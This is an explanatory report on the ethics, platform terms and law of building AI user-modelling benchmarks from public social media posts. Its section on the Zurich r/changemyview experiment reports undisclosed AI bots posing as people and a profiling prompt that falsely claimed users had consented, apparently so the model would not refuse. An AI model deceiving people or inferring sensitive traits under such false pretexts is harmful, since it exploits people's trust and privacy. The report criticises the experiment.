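On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million public Bluesky posts on the company's site. The posts came from Bluesky's "firehose", a live public feed of activity on the network. 404 Media reported that the dataset showed who wrote each post and when, and that its description listed machine learning research and experimentation as its purpose. According to Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face*, the dataset included each author's permanent account identifier, and there was a tool for finding people by that identifier.

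Van Strien's Bluesky dataset drew hundreds of angry replies, many from people who objected that nobody had asked their permission. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats. Van Strien had removed the data by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). Van Strien's apology said the approach had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Bluesky said it was looking at ways for users to express consent.

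People's posts continued to appear in datasets after the removal. Within about a week, 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* reported new collections of two million, eight million and 298 million posts on Hugging Face, and at least six others. Some of their makers mocked the people who had complained. The description of the largest dataset included an imaginary argument in which an angry user was told, "Then don't post."

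404 Media contrasted these releases with a dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts that researchers had used earlier that year. Those researchers had anonymised the posts and explained how people could have their data excluded. The article mentions no similar protest against them. Their precautions may have prevented one, or few Bluesky users may have heard of the dataset.

The protest led one person to withdraw a dataset, but researchers went on collecting Bluesky posts. *BluePrint* gathered its data four months after the protest, though it did offer a removal form. *PolitiSky24* (2025) labelled users' political stances from their public posts, while warning that others could misuse the labels for "unintended user profiling" or harassment. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, although it built its moderation test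 from much smaller samples.

### What makes people more or less willing

The 2016 Twitter survey shows most clearly what people object to. The researchers asked public account holders how they would feel if a study used one of their tweets under various conditions. The table shows how many would be somewhat or very uncomfortable.

| Condition | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| A computer analyses the tweet and no researcher reads it | 17% |
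| The researchers have no other information from your profile | 20% |
| They analyse it along with millions of other tweets | 21% |
| They quote it anonymously | 26% |
| Researchers read it | 37% |
| They analyse it along with only a few dozen others | 47% |
| They tell you afterwards | 50% |
| They also analyse your public profile, such as your location | 55% |
| They quote it with your username | 56% |
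| You had deleted it | 64% |
| They never tell you | 67% |

A benchmark such as Humanual combines conditions from both ends of the table. Models do most of the reading, and each person is one of thousands. But the researchers don't tell posters that their comments are being used, and they link each person's comments to a description of that person. Respondents judged each condition separately, so the percentages don't show how they would feel about the combination.

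Across the surveys, the most consistent influence on whether people accept research use of their posts is whether they are told about it. In the Twitter survey, 80% of respondents wanted to know if a researcher used their tweet, and 83% wanted to read the resulting article. Telling people afterwards helps less than asking first, but it is better than not telling them. It would also meet some of the demand for consent where researchers cannot get everyone's agreement in advance.

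The purpose of the research and the sensitivity of the information also matter, and they are hard to separate. Reddit users were more worried about researchers predicting their sexuality than about work to stop harassment, which might benefit them. This suggests that a profile recording someone's interest in gardening would probably bother few people, while one that guessed their sexuality would bother many more. General-purpose benchmarks may include both kinds of inference, and a single yes-or-no question about research would not capture the difference.

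Being quoted without their name seems to reassure people, perhaps more than it should, because searching for the exact words can still reveal who wrote them. The Twitter researchers did not check whether respondents knew this, and those who accepted anonymous quotation might have answered differently if they had known.

There is much less evidence on whether being able to withdraw makes people more willing to have their posts used. The strong reaction to using deleted tweets suggests that people expect deletions to be respected. Some commenters on the page for the two-million-post Bluesky dataset complained that Bluesky's guidelines required a way to delete users' content on request. In the ChatGPT study, some participants wanted to correct or remove wrong inferences, while others would keep accurate ones but restrict who could use them. None of these studies tested whether a removal form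 like *BluePrint*'s would make people more comfortable with having their posts collected.

### Why surveys and protests can both mislead

People answering a survey about a hypothetical study have to imagine it, which is hard to do for user modelling. *Beyond PII* found that people struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from a text. Someone who says they don't mind researchers using their posts may be thinking of word counts, rather than a model estimating their income or imitating how they argue. It's unclear which way this biases the results. People might object more if they understood what a model can do, but the participants in the ChatGPT study saw real inferences about themselves and were mostly curious.

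How researchers ask also changes the answer. In the Twitter survey, far fewer people objected to a computer analysing their tweet than to a person reading it. But when researchers gave 350 Facebook users complete scenarios in 2019, whether humans or computers did the analysis made no detectable difference. People may care who or what does the analysis when a question draws attention to it, but give it little weight when they judge a whole study.

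Protests have the advantage that people are reacting to something that really happened to their posts. But hundreds of angry replies cannot show what most of Bluesky's millions of users thought. Yan saw the episode as a sign of strong hostility to AI on the site, so some people may have been objecting to AI in general rather than to the lack of consent. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) groups complaints about AI from social media, including one from a person who had just learned that two years of comments on a platform had gone into training models. Such complaints show that people raise the subject without a researcher prompting them, though those who don't mind have little reason to write about it.

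Silence is not good evidence of acceptance either, because even people who learn they are in a dataset may think it pointless to object. Lenhart and Shilton (2025), in *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways?*, studied young adults' views on researchers' access to TikTok data, and the title suggests resignation more than approval. After the Bluesky protest, other people published datasets with far more posts and mocked those who had complained, which could easily discourage others from objecting.

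There appears to be no published study of what posters think about user-modelling benchmarks. The Reddit survey comes closest, because it covered full comment histories and predictions about people's earnings, but it did not mention imitation. Davoudi and colleagues showed volunteers who use X imitations of their own posts, but did not ask whether they minded, or how they would have felt if someone had done it without telling them.

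## What research ethics rules ask for

In the United States, research ethics rules usually allow researchers to use a tweet without permission, though many people in the 2016 Twitter survey believed the rules forbid it. A team that builds a benchmark from Reddit histories can comply fully with these rules without contacting anyone whose comments it uses.

### How a board handles a proposal

A researcher describes the planned study, and the ethics board or its staff first decide whether it counts as research on "human subjects". If it doesn't, the review ends. Otherwise, they check whether the study falls into an exempt category, which frees it from most federal requirements. Studies that aren't exempt get a closer review, in which the board weighs the risks and normally requires informed consent, though it can waive that requirement.

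Some researchers decide for themselves whether their study needs ethics review. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025), which analysed Reddit posts by job seekers, was eligible for "self-exemption" under its institution's guidelines, but the researchers still asked the ethics committee for informal advice. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout among cybersecurity workers on Reddit, had no board review because it used public data and involved no contact with anyone.

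Boards also treat similar studies differently. Two papers from September 2026 used Reddit posts to study teenagers and AI companions. One board reviewed and approved *What Parents Can See*, while *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* was judged during review not to be human subjects research. Neither decision required the researchers to ask the posters for consent.

### Applying the United States rule to a benchmark

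The federal rule is part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually shortened to 45 CFR 46. Its key terms are in HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does either of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person
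- "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information"

Private information includes behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. It also includes information that someone gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not be made public, such as a medical record. Private information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.

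Suppose a university team collects 20 Reddit comments from each of several thousand people, has a model write a profile of each person, and releases the results with user IDs. A board could apply the rule as follows.

1. Is this research? Yes, because the definition includes testing and evaluation meant to produce generalisable knowledge. The rule excludes journalism, biography and history that focus directly on particular individuals, but the team wants to learn about models.
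2. Does the rule apply? It covers research that a federal department conducts or supports. A company that pays for its own benchmark may fall outside it.
3. Does the team intervene or interact? No. It copies old comments and contacts nobody.
4. Is the information private? Probably not, because anyone could read the comments. The board that considered *Reading In-Between the Lines* (2020), a study of the commenting service Dissenter, found that its public posts carried "no reasonable expectation of privacy". If the board takes the same view here, the study has no human subjects and the review stops.
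5. Is the information identifiable? This matters only if the board considers some of it private. User IDs and exact wording can lead back to an account, though perhaps not to a name.
6. Does an exemption apply? Yes, even if the board considers the comments both private and identifiable.

The exemption covers secondary research, which HHS explains as re-using information that someone collected for another purpose. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, such research qualifies if it meets any one of several conditions. One is that the information is publicly available. Another is that researchers record it in a form that does not readily reveal who the people are, and do not contact or re-identify them. A team that relies on the first condition doesn't have to meet the second, so it could keep the usernames and still be exempt.

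The fourth step is the most doubtful, because people who expect strangers to read a comment may not expect anyone to compile their whole history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* leaves open whether anyone can reasonably expect privacy when surveillance is so widespread. If they can't, a test based on reasonable expectations would protect people less as tracking increased.

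The definition is also hard to apply to inferred traits, such as a model's guess that someone has an illness they never mentioned. It includes information that a researcher "generates", but private information must concern unobserved behaviour or be something the person provided, and the guess is neither. A board could reasonably decide that the guess is not private information, although the person might consider it more private than anything else in the dataset.

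The rule allows for some technical change. Federal agencies must reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years, with advice from re-identification experts, and assess which techniques generate identifiable private information. This could lead to closer review of models that work out who wrote an anonymous posting history, but it would do less about models that guess the income of someone they cannot name.

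*r/ADHD* (2026), a study of how people with ADHD manage time, explains that it is not human subjects research partly because the team collected no usernames, profile information or posting histories. A user-modelling benchmark can't give that reason because it uses posting histories. The federal definition doesn't state that compiling public comments makes them private, but some institutions recognise that combining data can change the risk. In *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County tells researchers to contact its research office if merging public datasets could make people easier to identify. Combining one person's comments from several forums could have the same effect.

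### What an exemption leaves open

A ruling that a study is "exempt" or "not human subjects research" determines how much oversight the study needs. It does not show that anyone agreed to take part. The relevant exemption is titled "Secondary research for which consent is not required", which does not mean that people consented by posting.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* notes that concerns about consent and users' expectations remained even though the posts were public. *Cyber Exodus* states that it infers something about the mental health of people who did not consent to be studied. The researchers therefore reported only group patterns and built no profiles of individual users. They also left r/ciso, a forum for security executives, out of group comparisons because only 12 of its posts showed symptoms and someone might have recognised an author. No board had required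 these precautions. A profiling benchmark could adopt some of them, but not the rule against individual profiles.

An exemption can also discourage researchers from thinking further about ethics. Gliniecka observes in *The ethics of publicly available data research* that some scholars start collecting data as soon as they have an exemption and give ethics no more attention. Gliniecka attributes this to negligence, but also to unclear guidelines and the limits of formal review. Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer illustrate those limits with an invented memo in which a university board reviews a social media study after the fact.

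Ethical approval may not satisfy the people studied. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a Reddit study whose authors reported having ethical approval. They later retracted the paper and apologised because it had distressed the community it was about.

### How often Reddit researchers mention consent

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and four colleagues reviewed 727 studies published between 2010 and mid-2020 that used Reddit data. Their results are in Zimmer and Hård af Segerstad's *AoIR Ethics* (2021), a collection of conference papers.

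| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an ethics board or similar review | 101 | 13.9% |
| Mentioned seeking consent | 44 | 6.1% |
| Quoted Reddit users directly | 207 | 28.5% |
| Printed identifiable usernames | 68 | 9.4% |

Most of the papers that mentioned consent used surveys or interviews, which usually require consent anyway. The reviewers say that researchers sought consent for other reasons in 11 papers, though by the reviewers' own figures it was 13. Either way, this is less than 2% of the total. Among the papers that mentioned ethics review without using surveys or interviews, the vast majority described the research as exempt. Readers often could not tell whether a board or the authors had decided this.

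A paper may not mention an ethics review that took place, so these figures do not show how many studies went unreviewed. In *Remember the Human*, Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) went on to examine 134 Reddit papers that discussed ethics in some way. These probably came from the same 727 papers, in which case fewer than one in five discussed ethics at all. The period studied also ended before language models made it cheap to profile thousands of people. Many of the recent papers discussed here contain ethics statements, but most of those statements explain why the researchers did not ask for consent.

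### Europe, professional guidelines and conferences

European boards do not follow the United States categories, and their powers differ. A Lancaster University committee approved the bipolar study by Jagfeld and colleagues after a fuller review than an exemption would involve, but the users still had no say. The University of Zurich's committee for arts and social sciences issues recommendations that researchers are not legally bound to follow.

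Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained when a board might allow research without consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Hurst would check four things:

- People face only the sort of risk they meet in daily life.
- No other scientific method can answer the question.
- The knowledge gained is worth going without consent.
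- Researchers tell people as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

Researchers working in a community would also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would from a school.

Hurst was discussing an experiment, and a board might not apply all these conditions to research on old comments. The conditions would be hard for many benchmarks to meet. Tests on volunteers or invented people can answer at least some of the same questions, and even *BluePrint*, which lets people withdraw, describes no attempt to notify them. The United States exemption for public information requires none of these conditions.

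The Association of Internet Researchers, an international academic society, publishes guidelines to help researchers think through a project. According to Retraction Watch, the guidelines describe the difficulties of getting informed consent online and urge researchers to reduce harm, including by considering what questions they ask. This advice is still relevant after a board exempts a project. But such guidelines leave much to the researcher's judgement, and a team that ignores them may face no penalty.

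Conferences have more leverage, because they can reject papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tells researchers in its code of ethics to get explicit consent when they create a dataset from real people's data, or to explain why they could not. This goes further than the United States rule, although a team may simply explain that there were too many people to ask.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, asks authors to complete a checklist. It includes questions about how they got consent from the people whose data they use, and whether an ethics board approved the collection or found it exempt. But these questions are in a section on human annotators and participants, which authors can skip if they say they had none. A team that sees commenters as writers, not as participants, could therefore skip the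 consent question, though it would still have to answer a separate question about whether its data identifies anyone.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich experiment involved both profiling and intervention. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a researcher there presented four planned studies to the ethics committee in April 2024, only one of which used AI bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full.

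The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. In that time, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on r/changemyview, according to The Decoder. One account posed as a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers did not tell users that a model had written the comments, which broke the forum's rules. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

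To personalise the arguments, the researchers had a second model infer traits such as ethnicity and politics from the posting history of the person they were answering. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprinted the model's instructions, which told it to look for clues such as slang, local sports teams and the forums the person used, and allowed it to answer "unknown". The instructions also falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so the model did not need to consider ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably feared the model would otherwise refuse.

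The committee does not seem to have reviewed this step. The moderators wrote in their announcement that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply that the project had produced important insights, the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. According to the moderators, the lead researcher received a formal warning.

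Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

The university later told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had started the study only after leaving the university in September 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning and the earlier defence of the project. The case also shows that an advisory committee can do little if researchers ignore its recommendations.

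### Separating the intervention from the profiling

Most of the criticism concerned the intervention. Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, and objected to manipulating people through deception without their consent. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University said it had harmed the forum because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. A benchmark built from downloaded comments does not deceive forum members or add fake participants to their discussions.

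The profiling would have remained even if the researchers had never posted a comment. It resembles what a trait-inference benchmark does, and in one respect it went further than Humanual, whose instructions bar the model from guessing demographics that a user has not stated. But benchmark builders may keep and share profiles long after a single conversation ends. Zurich's data protection commissioner expressed particular concern about the apparent profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported this.

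The United States rule would treat the two parts very differently. Replying to people is interaction, so it would have made them human subjects. The exemption for public information would not cover those replies, and Fresno State explains in its list of exempt categories that the exemption for certain behavioural experiments excludes deception unless people have agreed beforehand to be misled. But if the team had only downloaded the histories and inferred traits from them, a board could have ruled that the study had no human subjects.

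One moderator made a similar distinction, telling Retraction Watch that the team was happy to give researchers data and help, especially if they asked first. They said these researchers had crossed a line by "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". The outcry is therefore weak evidence against benchmarks as such. But the moderator's remarks are not general permission for benchmarks either, because the moderators had also complained about the profiling, and inferring a member's ethnicity or politics goes beyond observing what they wrote.

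## What platform terms permit

A study that needs no ethics review can still break the rules of the site its data came from. Platform terms are the contracts and policies a site sets for its users and for people who collect its data. Researchers sometimes cite these terms as a reason not to ask posters for consent, as the bipolar study did with Reddit's privacy policy, but permission from the company doesn't mean that the posters have consented.

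### Licence, access and consent

People who use X give the company a licence to what they post. X's terms of 9 October 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, let the company analyse users' text and train AI models on it. An earlier 2026 version, which ConductAtlas also recorded, let X make posts available to "other companies, organizations or individuals" without paying the users who wrote them.

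The team gets access from X by accepting a separate developer contract. The man is not a party to that contract and will probably never hear of it.

He has therefore agreed that X may share his posts, and X has agreed that the team may use them. These agreements are not informed consent, because nobody told him about the study. The licence also lets others use his posts only "subject to our terms and conditions", which forbid much of the profiling that a benchmark requires. If he had read every document, he would have had good reason to expect that the team would not guess his politics.

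Users' consent cannot replace the platform's permission. X forbids developers to infer users' politics or health, with no exception for users who agree. A team could collect volunteers' posts through X's API, infer their politics with their consent, and still break its contract with X.

### X's rules for people who collect posts

X's rules are detailed, and the main ones are in its developer agreement of 17 October 2025 and two undated documents, *Developer Policy* and *Restricted Use Cases*, cited here as they stood in April 2026.

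| Step in building a benchmark | X's rule | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts | Analysis only as X has explicitly approved | Developer agreement |
| Using them for a new purpose | Fresh approval from X | *Developer Policy* |
| Inferring traits | No inferring or storing of health, politics, religion, ethnicity, sexuality, union membership, crimes or financial trouble | *Restricted Use Cases* |
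| Training | No training or fine-tuning of "a foundation or frontier model" | Developer agreement |
| Sharing | Mainly post and user IDs, with no public release of full posts | *Restricted Use Cases* |
| Handling deleted posts | Reasonable efforts to delete copies as soon as possible, and within 24 hours of a written request from X or the user | Developer agreement |

A benchmark that labels X users as left-wing or right-wing clearly breaks these rules. Income is harder to judge because the ban covers only a "negative financial status or condition". A model could apparently report that someone is rich but not that they are in debt, so researchers would not know whether an answer was allowed until the model had given it.

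Age and hobbies are not on X's list of sensitive traits, but X also forbids "individual profiling or psychographic segmentation" in a passage about surveillance, a ban that could cover them. X's plain-language summary, from May 2026, describes the forbidden activity as profiling users "without consent", so profiling volunteers might be acceptable for traits not on the list. X allows aggregate analysis of sensitive traits if nobody stores user IDs or other personal data, but a test that follows individuals could rarely meet that condition.

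X's developer agreement bans using posts to train a "foundation or frontier model" but does not mention testing. A team could argue that comparing existing models on X posts is allowed if X has approved the analysis. But the agreement also forbids giving third parties access to posts except where it expressly permits this, and sending posts to a model provider might count. The training ban might not cover a small simulator, but the plain-language summary is broader and rules out using X data to train machine learning models other than X's own Grok.

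Two of X's documents set different limits on how much data developers may share. *Restricted Use Cases* allows up to 50,000 full posts or user records per recipient per day, while the *Developer Policy* allows 500. A benchmark with 20 posts from each of 5,000 people contains 100,000 posts, so sharing it with another team would take two days under the first limit and 200 days under the second. *Restricted Use Cases* also lets academics share unlimited IDs for non-commercial research, but the *Developer Policy* allows only as many as the research needs and X has approved.

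European researchers can also seek data under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires the largest platforms to give certain researchers access. X limits this access to non-commercial research on systemic risks in the European Union, such as threats to elections. A team studying how well a model imitates ordinary users would probably struggle to qualify.

### Reddit's promises about deletion

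Reddit restricted its API in 2023. In an August 2024 letter to the company, Zoe Lofgren, a member of the US Congress, wrote that the change was aimed at large AI companies but also disrupted many research tools and archives, even though Reddit had promised to keep access free for researchers (Lofgren, 2024). She also mentioned a new partnership with OpenMined, a group that works on privacy-protecting access to data.

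NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment by a research lab in Rio de Janeiro, found that Reddit's API was free for non-commercial and research use but did not give access to all public content. The number of posts the API returned for the same query changed with the sorting option. Two teams that follow the same published method may therefore collect different posts.

In May 2024 Reddit published a policy on the use of its public content, which Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) described as one of the first such policies from a large social platform. Companies that license Reddit data may not use deleted posts or pass content to law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand*. Google and OpenAI pay for such licences. In June 2025 Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, told Fortune (2025) that these agreements let Reddit enforce protections for users,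 including "the right to delete your content".

Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* raises doubt about whether anyone can remove a deleted post from a model's training data. The same doubt applies to a simulator trained on a benchmark.

Reddit also has little control over copies that researchers get from third parties. Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit posts, supplied researchers and moderators for years. Reagle recounts in *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* that Pushshift had trouble keeping up with deletion requests and that some people used it specifically to find deleted messages. This was one of the reasons given for cutting off its access to Reddit's API in 2023. People who deleted a comment on Reddit had to opt out of Pushshift separately.

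### Bluesky's settings for reuse

Bluesky has much less control over who collects its users' posts because outsiders can run a relay, a service that gathers posts from the whole network into one stream. Running a relay costs $34 a month, according to *Interoperation in the AT Protocol Ecosystem* by Bluesky's bnewbold.net.

In March 2025, four months after the protest over the million-post dataset, Bluesky proposed settings that would let users say how others may reuse their posts. Fediverse Report lists four categories: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving, and bridging to other social networks. Each choice would apply to the whole account and to every app built on the same protocol. The default would be "undefined", which would leave each project to decide whether to use the data.

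Public releases such as *BluePrint* would come under bulk datasets, and training a simulator presumably under generative AI. If a team profiled thousands of people but published only the scores, it's unclear whether either setting would apply. None of the four categories concerns inferring sensitive traits, so a user who allowed bulk datasets couldn't separately refuse political labels like those in PolitiSky24.

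Developers were still discussing the settings as a proposal in 2026. One of them, ngerakines, wants more specific choices, because someone might let an AI system look up their posts when answering a question but refuse to have them used in training.

According to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*, Bluesky says the settings would carry "ethical weight" but would not be legally enforceable. White considers them a good technical foundation, but points out that they depend on scrapers choosing to obey and that some AI companies have ignored similar requests. Because the default is "undefined", most accounts would probably express no preference. The settings would still let people refuse before anyone collected their posts, whereas a removal form helps only afterwards.

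### What the courts have decided

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that the company's bots had copied posts without permission to train its model Claude. The claims include breach of Reddit's user agreement and interference with its contracts with users. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that the dispute was really about copyright, which federal law governs.

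Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's suit against Anthropic back to state court on 30 March 2026. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect essentially the same rights, but she found that each of Reddit's claims involved something more. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that the contract claim also concerned how the bots got access and whether they impaired Reddit's systems. The interference claim rested on Reddit's obligation to protect users' privacy. In an earlier tentative order, Thompson had mentioned the use of people's personal data without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit’s Bid to Remand Anthropic Scraping Suit Has Tentative Nod* (2026).

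The ruling decides which court hears the case. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits as of late September.

Reddit's other main case concerns technical barriers. Reddit accuses SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search company, of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results by getting past SearchGuard, a system that blocks bots. At the end of July 2026, MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported that Judge Paul Engelmayer had let the main claims proceed under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted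 work.

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any person can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Engelmayer rejected this argument and compared SearchGuard to a door that opens for residents but not for other visitors. If later rulings agree, it could be illegal for a bot to evade such a barrier, even to reach posts that any person can read. That would weaken the argument that anyone who may read a post may also collect it by any means.

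Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition in its case against SerpApi and Perplexity because copyright law overrode them, while Judge Thompson let claims with the same names survive against Anthropic. The SerpApi and Perplexity case has continued. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that Perplexity dropped its attempt to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit.

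Asking bots to stay away from a page has less legal force than blocking them. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in a case against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt, a file site owners use to make such requests, did not breach the DMCA's rules on bypassing access controls. Sookman (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. Bluesky modelled its proposed settings on robots.txt, so ignoring them would probably not breach these DMCA rules either.

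Two earlier rulings favoured Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data. In January 2024 a California federal judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. In May 2024 another judge there dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data as it then stood. He held that X could not use its terms to control the copying of public posts whose copyright belonged mostly to users. Thompson's ruling suggests that a platform has a better chance if it complains about the method of access or users' privacy as well as the copying.

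Posters are not parties to any of these cases, but their interests have helped Reddit. Engelmayer accepted that bypassing Reddit's protections could damage its reputation, partly because people talk more candidly about subjects such as addiction and trauma when they can delete their posts. If Reddit wins, it will gain more control over who copies the posts, but the people who wrote them may still have no say over which companies it licenses them to.

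SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, made a similar criticism in The Salem News, saying that Reddit wants to make money from posts without users' consent. He added, "The people who wrote it own it." Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* confirms that Reddit users generally keep the copyright in their posts. Users' copyright does little to help SerpApi on consent, since there is no sign that SerpApi asked users either.

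None of these rulings concerns a university team that collected posts through an official API. Such a team faces much less legal risk from the cases about evading barriers, but it still has to follow the API's terms.

### Releasing identifiers instead of text

X prefers that teams share a dataset by publishing only the post IDs. Another team can then send those IDs to X to retrieve the text, a step X calls "rehydrating". If someone has since deleted a post or made their account private, X doesn't return that post. The post is excluded even if the person doesn't know the dataset exists, and the dataset's builders don't have to trace everyone who downloaded it.

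This makes it hard to repeat a test. Suppose each post has a probability *d* of disappearing before the second team fetches it, independently of the others. The chance that a history of *n* posts is still complete is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If 5% of posts disappear at random, only about 36% of 20-post histories remain complete. Real losses would be more uneven, because someone who closes an account removes every post at once. People who delete old posts also probably care more about privacy than average, so the remaining sample would increasingly consist of people who leave everything online.

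Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing each model's score on every test item. A later team can then recalculate the old averages using only the items that are still available. But this doesn't work well if those items have lost some of the earlier posts used for profiling, because the new model then has less information than the old one had.

Recording the collection date also helps others understand why results differ. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested personas of 40 fictional characters and 35 public figures against votes from a personality website. Their paper, *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, gives the retrieval date of the votes as 30 June 2026.

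Releasing only post IDs protects people who delete their posts, but it exposes those whose posts are still up, because an ID leads to the live post and its author's username. The exposure is worse if the dataset includes profiles, because a label such as "income: below average" would then be tied to a particular account. Dataset builders could avoid this added exposure by keeping the labels on their own server and scoring other teams' answers there.

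A team that publishes post IDs still has to decide what to do with its own copy of the posts. X's developer agreement covers posts and any "derivative works", so the team may also have to change any profile based on a deleted post. To do that, it would have to check regularly which posts had disappeared and rebuild the affected profiles.

### Breaking the terms and keeping them

A team that breaks a platform's terms breaks an agreement with a company, but whether it also wrongs the people who posted depends largely on which rule it breaks. X's *Developer Policy* forbids researchers to publish findings about content that violates X's rules unless X agrees in writing. This restriction protects X from embarrassment at least as much as it protects users, and a researcher could have a good moral defence for ignoring it to show how much abuse the site hosts.

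X has also used its terms against critics. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped public posts for research, but a federal court dismissed the case. Knight Institute (2024) reported that X then changed its terms, effective 15 November 2024, to make users liable for $15,000 if they accessed more than a million posts in a day in violation of the terms. The institute warned that this would stifle independent research.

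The same defence is much weaker for a team that infers users' sexuality or keeps their deleted posts. The rules against these practices protect users, and breaking them for a general-purpose benchmark does nothing to hold the platform to account. It can also harm other researchers, because platforms may respond to misuse by restricting everyone. When Reddit cut off Pushshift, researchers and moderators who had respected people's deletions lost access to the archive too.

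Following a platform's terms does not show that a study is ethical, though researchers sometimes assume it does. A company that licenses Reddit comments may follow every rule even though no commenter agreed to its project. Terms can also change quickly, and X says it may revise its *Developer Policy* without notice. If following the terms were enough to make a study ethical, a revision could make the same study unethical overnight, even though nothing had changed for the people in it.

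Platform terms are useful evidence of what users could reasonably expect. A team that infers illnesses from X posts can hardly argue that users should have expected it, because X publicly forbids it. Bluesky's proposed settings would be better evidence because each user would make the choice. A team that ignored a user's refusal might not breach a contract, but it could no longer claim not to know what that user wanted.

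## What privacy law requires

Platform terms bind only those who have accepted them, but privacy law can protect a poster who has no agreement with the researchers. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers public posts as well as private messages. US state laws and China's national privacy law treat public posts differently.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Lukas lives in Leipzig and comments on an open forum under a made-up username. In six years he has written 400 comments about night shifts, rising rents and trouble sleeping, and once mentioned that he has diabetes. A private research institute in Berlin copies his comments, replaces his username with a code and keeps the key that links the two. A model then labels him "probably depressed" and "votes left", though he has said neither. The institute publishes his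 comments and labels in a benchmark covering 5,000 people without telling any of them.

### Personal data and profiling

The GDPR applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Lukas's comments relate to him because they express his views. In September 2025, the EU's highest court confirmed that opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who hold them, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). The case involved the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

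The labels relate to Lukas too, even if they are wrong. In 2017 the same court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data.

He is probably also identifiable. The GDPR lists online identifiers among the things that can identify someone, and the institute has his username and six years of his remarks about his job and city.

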